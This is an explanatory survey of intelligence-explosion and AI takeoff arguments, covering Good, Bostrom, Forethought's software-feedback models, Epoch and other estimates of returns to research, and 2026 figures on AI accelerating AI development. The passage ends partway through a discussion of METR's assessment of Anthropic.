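# Where a Machine-Intelligence Takeoff Could Start, When, and How Fast It Could Go

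## What is an intelligence explosion, and where might one begin?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further, and progress accelerates until machines far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and for decades it circulated mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It now bears on the ordinary work of AI companies, which already use AI to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought ask what would follow if such systems could handle the whole cycle of AI development without people.

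### The terms

A takeoff is the period in which machine ability rises from roughly human level to far beyond it, however long that takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace, who ran a reading group on the book, summarised his categories in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

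An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI improves AI and progress accelerates as a result. A takeoff could also happen without this feedback, for example if human researchers did all the work of taking machines from human level to far beyond it over eighty years. Most explosion scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

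Software progress is any improvement in AI that does not come from more computing power, such as better algorithms, data or training methods. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for three months. A year later it has 20,000 chips of the same type and a training method that needs a quarter of the computation to reach any given ability. Computing power has doubled and software efficiency has quadrupled, so effective compute has grown eightfold. With the old method, matching the new three-month run would have taken 80,000 chips. In practice, effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*, which separates feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production.

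Writers on the subject often conflate three separate questions: when human-level AI will arrive, which field will produce it, and how fast ability will grow afterwards. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he thought it reasonable to expect superintelligence only years after that. Someone else could expect human-level AI soon but slow progress beyond it. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, kept the questions apart by measuring the explosion only from the point when an AI can do the job of a researcher in an AI laboratory. They treated everything before that as build-up, to be debated separately.

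### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument fits in a few lines. With its unstated steps written out, it runs:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn, and the steps do not become too small or too slow.
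5. Nothing stops the machines or their owners from carrying on.
6. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on line 4, the assumption that each improvement leaves the next one easy enough. He did not defend that assumption, though he thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably". If each machine designs a successor 10% more able than itself, ability multiplies by about 117 after fifty generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, ability never gets more than about 21% above where it started, even though every machine still designs a better one.

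The argument assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He thought denying this thesis was the most promising way to resist the argument. David Thorstad takes this approach in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. One of his examples is drug development. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Good could still be right, because in his scenario the number and skill of researchers would rise while ideas got harder to find. Settling the question requires showing whether research ability would rise faster than the difficulty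 of finding new ideas.

An intelligence explosion is also different from what Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of work, and the workers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings at some point. Either explosion could happen without the other, because machines could run faster without thinking any better, or think better at the same speed.

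Good thought that if engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence at all, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the figure. He was replying to the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good's guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry and learn from positive and negative reinforcement has held up well. He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

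### The routes

Good mostly had a designed machine in mind, though he also priced a simulated brain (a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron) and doubted that anyone would pay. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, widened the field to four routes:

- computers that are themselves superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity;
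- interfaces so close that the person and the computer together count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

All of these except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought that amplifying human minds was very likely much easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people.

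Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives Bostrom's five paths: artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom's addition to Vinge's list is whole-brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain's function by copying its structure in enough detail. He also disagreed with Vinge about interfaces. According to *SRG 4*, Grace's notes on the rest of the chapter, Bostrom judged implants unlikely to produce superintelligence because surgery carries health risks, eyes and ears already carry information to the brain well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks behind them.

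Bostrom argued that having several plausible paths to superintelligence makes its eventual arrival more likely. This is true only to the extent that the paths can fail independently. Brain emulation and AI both need a great deal of cheap computation, so a long stall in hardware progress would delay both.

### Bostrom's formula

For the speed of a takeoff Bostrom offered an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

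Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $dI/dt$ is its rate of improvement. $O$ is optimisation power, the amount of capable effort going into making the system smarter, whether from people or from the system itself. $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort. If a laboratory doubles its effective effort and the problem stays equally hard, the system improves twice as fast. If the problem also becomes twice as hard, the rate of improvement stays the same.

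The equation is true by definition, as Grace notes, so it yields no forecast until somebody specifies how $O$ and $R$ behave. Suppose the system does all the research on itself, so that $O$ grows in proportion to $I$. With constant recalcitrance, $dI/dt = kI$, where $k$ is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises, then $dI/dt = kI^2$. The solution, starting from $I_0$, is

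$$I(t) = \frac{I_0}{1 - kI_0t}$$

which reaches infinity at the finite time $t = 1/(kI_0)$. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. And if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel, and the system improves by the same amount each year however clever it gets. The feedback loop is complete in all of these cases, and only one of them runs to infinity.

The choice of growth curve greatly changes the predicted timeline. In one version of Bostrom's model that Thorstad examines, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. This version assumes that outsiders contribute a constant effort, equal to the machine's own initial effort, and that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Exponential growth with a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce the same thousandfold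 gain. Thorstad also warns against extending a steep curve just because it has been steep so far. World population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 implied an infinite population by 2026.

Bostrom expected optimisation power to surge twice, first when human-level AI attracted money and talent, and again when the project reached what he called crossover, the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace doubted that crossover would come easily, because a product can contribute to its own development and still speed it up very little. In her example, Google makes its search product 10% faster. Its employees spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching, so the change saves 0.05% of their time and speeds up the next improvement by a factor of about 1.0005. More money doesn't reliably bring progress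 either. When Grace compared public funding for renewable energy, which jumped around 1980, with measures of how the technologies improved, she found surprisingly little relation.

Bostrom assessed recalcitrance separately for each route. Public health and diet face steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement should get easier as methods improve and then harder again, and children take time to grow up. Vast effort already goes into improving organisations, and it raises the world's productivity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He thought AI might be easier to improve. One missing insight could be holding up a system whose other parts were ready, a machine that learned to read could quickly absorb the contents of the internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. That last possibility is close to what later writers call a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power larger than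 the first human-level AI needs, so that many copies could run at once.

Grace objected that developers would probably have used up these easy gains on the way to human level. The history of language models supports her, at least on the gains from reading, because the models learned from enormous quantities of internet text long before anyone could have called them human-level researchers. Such gains can also be made only once. Without them, a fast takeoff depends on a very large rise in optimisation power, a point on which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disagreed in a long debate.

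### Accelerators, speed bumps and bottlenecks

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California, listed more concrete influences on progress toward machine intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Their accelerators were more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, economic incentive, and the advantage of being first. Their speed bumps were an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and a decision not to build machine intelligence.

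The list concerns how soon AI arrives, but parts of it also apply to what happens next. Extra hardware would let a laboratory run more machine researchers, and running out of easy discoveries is the same thing as rising recalcitrance. Human-made data is less relevant at this stage because, as Grace argues, a system that has already learned from the world's text cannot gain as much from reading it again.

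Loosemore and Goertzel asked whether anything would stop machine intelligence from climbing from human level to a hundred or a thousand times that. They considered seven possible limits that Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher, had posted to a mailing list: economic growth, available investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth, and delays from the speed of light. They would have counted even a century-long climb as an explosion of sorts.

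They quickly dismissed the economic limits, arguing that a working prototype would draw governments and companies into an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, whatever the growth rate. They took hardware limits more seriously. If the first human-level AI needed a top supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds of such machines in a couple of years but not a million, and the early stages would go slowly. They thought limited bandwidth between machines mattered less, because research splits into enough separate problems to keep all the machines busy. They also considered an objection missing from Sandberg's list, that human thought may depend on quantum computation. They replied that no evidence supports this and that needing quantum hardware would cause only a short delay.

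Their replies on software complexity, bandwidth inside a single machine and light-speed delay all fall back on the same argument, that a system unable to think more deeply could still think faster. Neurons signal about once a millisecond, so a brain-like design on silicon could be sped up a thousandfold. This argument is weaker than it looks because it applies to a machine that starts out as slow as a brain. Developers already run AI on fast electronic chips, so much of that speed-up is in use from the start.

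Loosemore and Goertzel had the most trouble with experiments as a limit on the speed of research. They granted that some physical processes may be impossible to speed up, and that nobody can know in advance which ones. But they argued that laboratories today complain that scientists are scarce and expensive, and seldom that experiments are slow. Since it would be a strange coincidence if both limits applied at once, they concluded that the limit on experiments must be further off. That is a fair inference about the present, but a takeoff would remove the shortage of scientists, and research would then be held back by the next limit, wherever it is. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that they had no solid basis for saying where.

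The lists reduce to a handful of places where a takeoff could start, each with a standing objection.

| Where a takeoff could start | Limit most often raised against it |
|---|---|
| AI software research | Good ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes computing power |
| Computer chips | Physical experiments and new factories take time |
| Neuroscience and whole-brain emulation | Scanning a brain in enough detail, then turning the images into a working model |
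| Human enhancement | Enhanced children need decades to grow up, and implants carry health risks |
| Organisations and the wider economy | Vast existing effort yields only slow growth in productivity |

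## Could AI that improves AI software start a takeoff?

A company can run a better algorithm on chips it already owns, so a takeoff that began in AI software research would not have to wait for new chip factories or for enhanced children to grow up. Whether this research could speed itself up enough to start an intelligence explosion depends largely on one number, the returns to research, and published estimates of it fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion.

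### The loop

Suppose AI systems can do everything that the human researchers at an AI company now do, and the company sets them to work on AI software. The loop then has four steps:

1. The AI researchers look for better algorithms, training methods and data, and test their ideas on the company's chips.
2. They find an improvement that halves the computation needed for a given quality of work.
3. The same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, or a smaller number of more capable ones.
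4. The stronger workforce goes looking for the next improvement.

Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps getting faster. They assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed after full automation. The assumption is unrealistic but useful, because any acceleration must then come from software alone.

The AI workforce could be large from the start. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computing to do what an expert does in one second of thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only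 a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved.

Researchers find the easy ideas first, as Thorstad described with his fishing pond, and this works against the loop. Eth and Davidson give a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

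Suppose instead that the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from two to three to four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinity at month eight. Research gets harder in both versions, but the outcome depends on whether the work needed for a doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two each time the workforce doubles.

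### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for this contest in 1995, when he was trying to explain growth in whole economies. Researchers at Epoch AI applied it to software in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, on the grounds that software research is the closest stand-in for the research that AI development depends on. With units chosen to remove a constant, it reads:

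$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,F(L,K)^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of computing power yields, and $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it improves.
- $L$ is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- $K$ is experiment compute.
- $F(L,K)$ is research input, a function that combines labour and experiment compute into one quantity.
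- $\beta$, a number above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- $\lambda$, a number between zero and one, allows for people getting in each other's way. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling research input doubles the speed of progress. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it raises the speed by only about half.

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software, $g_A = A^{-\beta}F^{\lambda}$. If research input stays the same, as it would with a fixed team of human researchers, growth slows as $A$ rises because each further improvement is harder to find.

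Full automation changes this, because better software lets the same chips do more research labour. Assume for the moment that research input as a whole grows in step with $A$. Then, with $c$ as a constant,

$$g_A = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

and growth speeds up as software improves whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The returns to research are the ratio of the two, $r = \lambda/\beta$. Above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1, software grows exponentially, and below 1 it keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. The time for each doubling, $T$, follows from the one before it:

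$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\beta-\lambda} = T \times 2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$$

Take $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling of three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on $r$:

| Returns to research, $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 19 months |
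| 1.0 | the same | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 160 months |

So lowering $r$ from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the time from a year and a half to more than thirteen years. At $r = 1.2$ each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after about 27 months. Nobody should take the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone working on these models does, and he shows that reaching it would require the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink towards zero.

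Ord also notes that $A$ measures efficiency, so in this model the supply of research labour explodes whether or not that labour becomes more intelligent. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since an AI company could also spend its research effort on making AI more intelligent.

The equation has a practical advantage, which is that researchers can estimate $r$ before anyone automates anything. When software and research input both grow at steady rates, $\beta g_A$ must equal $\lambda g_F$, where $g_F$ is the growth rate of research input. Therefore

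$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_F}$$

If software efficiency has doubled three times while research input doubled twice, $r$ is 3/2, or 1.5. Most of the estimates below come from some version of this division.

### What fixed computing power does to the loop

The derivation above skipped a difficulty. Better software gives a company more AI researchers, but it does not give them more chips for their experiments, so doubling $L$ need not double research input. How much it helps depends on the form of $F$. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists have long used for combining labour and capital:

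$$F(L,K) = L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is labour's share of research input. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers while experiment compute stays the same raises research input by about 41%. Under this form, adding labour always raises research input, but by less than increasing both labour and compute by the same proportion would.

With $K$ fixed and $L$ growing in step with $A$, research input grows only as $A^{\alpha}$. The growth rate of software becomes proportional to $A^{\alpha\lambda-\beta}$, and the condition for acceleration becomes

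$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\beta} = \alpha r > 1$$

If labour's share is one half, the loop accelerates only when $r$ is above 2. Even a quick comparison of published figures has to account for this, because some writers report $\lambda/\beta$ and others report that ratio already multiplied by $\alpha$.

 The multiplied version will go by the name of adjusted $r$ here.

Cobb-Douglas also fixes the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1. If the true elasticity is lower, a fixed stock of chips eventually stops the acceleration, however high $r$ is. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but their results were inconclusive.

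### The case for returns above 1

Eth and Davidson looked for evidence of the value of $r$ in past human research. Their best-documented case is image recognition. According to Epoch AI, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated $r$ at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4.

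Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs that solve a type of logic puzzle). Eth and Davidson added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the American programming workforce and the number of computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an $r$ of 4. They rightly put little weight on this figure, since most programmers don't spend their time inventing algorithms.

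They then raised the estimate to account for two kinds of progress that these figures leave out. One is improvements made to a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning or scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in stages. The other is new capabilities, as opposed to achieving old ones more efficiently. Either might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and with both included, their best guess was roughly 1 to 4.

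All of this data comes from a period when computing power was growing fast. To allow for hardware staying fixed, Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5 to 2. They still judged an explosion "at least decently likely", partly because AI researchers might learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, had predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the new range is proportionally centred on the threshold of 1, so the historical data alone give little reason to favour either outcome.

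Progress could be fast even if it eventually fizzles, because over the first year the starting speed can matter as much as whether progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson worked through a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and $r$ is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about thirty times as efficient in ten months, before the slowdown becomes obvious. If $r$ is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19 days, then 12, then 7.6.

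Eventually $r$ has to fall, because there must be a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson saw no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. Human abilities vary widely, and the first fully capable AI researchers will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns the argument into a simulation. The simulation begins on the day a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think at 30 times human speed, a 900-fold increase in research labour. It assumes that computing power then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. It uses the Jones equation with a Cobb-Douglas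 research input.

The results depend mainly on three quantities. The first jump in the speed of software progress could be from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8. Adjusted $r$ ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden got their median for adjusted $r$ by starting from Epoch's computer vision figure and changing it step by step:

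| Reason for the change | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Hardware no longer reaches new scales, each with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Researchers use up more of the easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

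Davidson and Houlden set labour's share of research input at one half. If experiment compute had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, their equation would halve the estimate from 4 to 2. Carrying that through the later steps in proportion would give a final figure of about 0.8, and the typical simulated run would decelerate from the start. They cut the estimate only to 3 because they think the most valuable experiments are about as large as a leading training run, and that growing compute has not let companies run more of those. They also thought that work on fine-tuning and scaffolding needs less compute. These arguments are reasonable, but whether the typical run accelerates or decelerates at first depends on them.

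Davidson and Houlden estimated the first jump in several ways. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software progress would run 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was asked. The simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. In that model, thirty times as many researchers raise the pace only 2.8-fold because they duplicate work, while thirty times the thinking speed raises it 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious and because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

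The ceiling is the most speculative part. They guessed that training the first fully capable AI researcher would take $10^{28}$ arithmetic operations, against about $10^{24}$ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. That leaves four orders of magnitude of room for improvement before software matches the brain, or two to six allowing for uncertainty. They added another four to ten for learning more efficiently than humans do. A person takes in perhaps a billion data points in thirty years, very few for a brain with a hundred trillion connections, and many of them have nothing to do with work. In the simulation, adjusted $r$ falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there, and progress slows from then on.

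Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges and measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent rate:

| Progress | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

They assumed that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall AI progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress at the old pace. At the recent rate, effective compute grows about a thousandfold in three years. They did not expect thirty years of progress in one year without a change in the whole approach to AI. In a version where automation arrives gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32%, probably because that version uses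 more favourable values for $r$ and for the ceiling.

These chances depend heavily on the initial jump in the speed of software progress. If software progress became 8 times faster and stayed that fast for a year, that alone would produce four years' worth of AI progress. Further acceleration adds little at first. With the median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 89% in the earlier example, because Davidson and Houlden account for duplicated work and for labour being only half of research input. Someone who doubts that $r$ is above 1 could therefore still accept their three-year result if they believe in the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the exact numbers.

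### A model stretched beyond its data

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) argued in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that neither the data nor the Jones equation can support such strong conclusions. Their own first estimates favored an explosion. Measuring research input by the number of published papers, they estimated $r$ at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and the whole range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was above 1.

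They did not trust those figures. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas that came from other fields. For instance, language models commonly use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting staff and chips at AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise $r$.

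The measures of output have problems too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume a constant pace. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have changed that pace.

A second estimate uses the inputs at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 instead of counting papers. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means software efficiency multiplies by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, each year.

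| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 1.1 a year |
| Growth of computing power | 1.3 a year |
| Growth of research labour | 0.85 a year |
| Compute's share of research input | 0.67 |

The share comes from spending. In a competitive market a company should spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, and Ho and Whitfill guessed that between 59% and 75% of research money goes on compute. Weighting the two inputs by their shares gives the growth of research input:

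$$g_F = 0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$$

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_F} = \frac{1.1}{1.15} \approx 0.95$$

That is close enough to 1 to leave the question open, if research input could keep growing in step with software. In a software-only explosion it could not, because computing power stays fixed and only labour grows. Labour's share is 0.33, so under Cobb-Douglas

$$\alpha r = 0.33 \times 0.95 \approx 0.32$$

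and the loop fizzles. With $\lambda = 1$ and a first doubling of three months, each doubling would take about 1.6 times as long as the last, and ten of them would take roughly 55 years.

The same correction applies to the estimates from papers, because it concerns what happens after automation, not how anyone measured the past. It lowers the language-model figure from 1.89 to about 0.6 and the computer vision figure to about 0.4. The gap between 0.3 and 0.6 still matters, because at 0.6 ten doublings would take about five years.

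This is a more serious objection to an explosion than the complaints about data, because those could push $r$ in either direction. Its strength depends on compute's share of research spending. If that share were half instead of two-thirds, the language-model figure would fall only to about 0.95.

Ho and Whitfill also doubted that the equation holds during a takeoff. Jones wrote it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas a software explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Without a limit on parallel work, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also treats more AI as equivalent to better AI, but unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have achieved very little.

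They proposed experiments. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how many useful algorithms each group finds. This would test labour's share far more directly than guessing it from spending. Researchers could also try new algorithms on small models and then on large ones to find out how often the results carry over. If they usually do, small experiments could replace many large ones.

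A third set of experiments would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Ho and Whitfill said they would think an explosion less likely if most software progress came from data. They admitted some of these tests would need as much compute as a leading company's training run, which few organisations can afford. They also did not expect experiments to settle everything.

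### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research organisation GovAI, challenged the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The Jones equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divided software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

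An explosion in this model needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divided software growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 and got returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Returns for capability were higher, at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Both conditions held in 49% of simulated draws. Tadepalli warned that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it only describes what happens across the range of published inputs.

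The calculation leaves out experiment compute. Dividing the same software growth by Ho and Whitfill's figure for research input, 1.15, would give 0.8 instead of 1.07, even before correcting for fixed chips.

The rate of software progress is uncertain. Tadepalli combined four estimates, three of which lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, 0.09, comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the model's scale, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

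The low figure alone would put $r$ at about 0.1, which is an underestimate because an innovation that helps only large models would still help the large models that companies already have. But the figure suggests that past software progress relied on growing hardware more than the headline rates imply, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth.

At the other extreme, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of AI software as a whole improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate in Ho and Whitfill's calculation doubles $r$ to about 2. Holding compute fixed lowers it to about 0.7, so even the fastest estimate does not produce an explosion if labour's share is only a third.

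Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the loop already sustains itself, with people still doing part of the research. They multiplied three quantities: the returns to research, the amount by which better AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise AI's abilities. If the product is above 1, progress would accelerate without more staff or computing power.

They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself only if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents launched, and that percentage has been rising.

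## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on what AI engineers said about their own productivity. More evidence came out in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures and Anthropic opened some of its records to an outside evaluator. The evaluator's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI.

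Other published figures range from 1.1 to 52, mainly because some measure how much AI speeds up coding, some all of a researcher's work, and some the growth in what new models can do. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and AI makes that half four times as fast. A week's work then takes five-eighths of a week, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. But software progress also depends on compute for experiments. If labour and compute count equally, and compute grows no faster than before, software improves about 1.26 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest, capability grows only about 1.13 times as fast.

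"Faster research" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends measuring serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster everyone at a company would have to work without AI to get as much done as they now do with it. A tenfold speed-up in this sense is worth much more than ten times as many staff, because a larger staff would duplicate some work. It is also worth more than having AI do 90% of the work, since people may spend much of their time explaining tasks to the AI and checking the results. Below, "researcher speed-up" means serial labour acceleration.

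### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the analysis. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the evaluators neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models themselves.

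Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the case uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores on this index rose before and after October 2025:

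| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. According to Brinsa, changing the assumption about difficulty produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

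METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's own figures would be the better guide.

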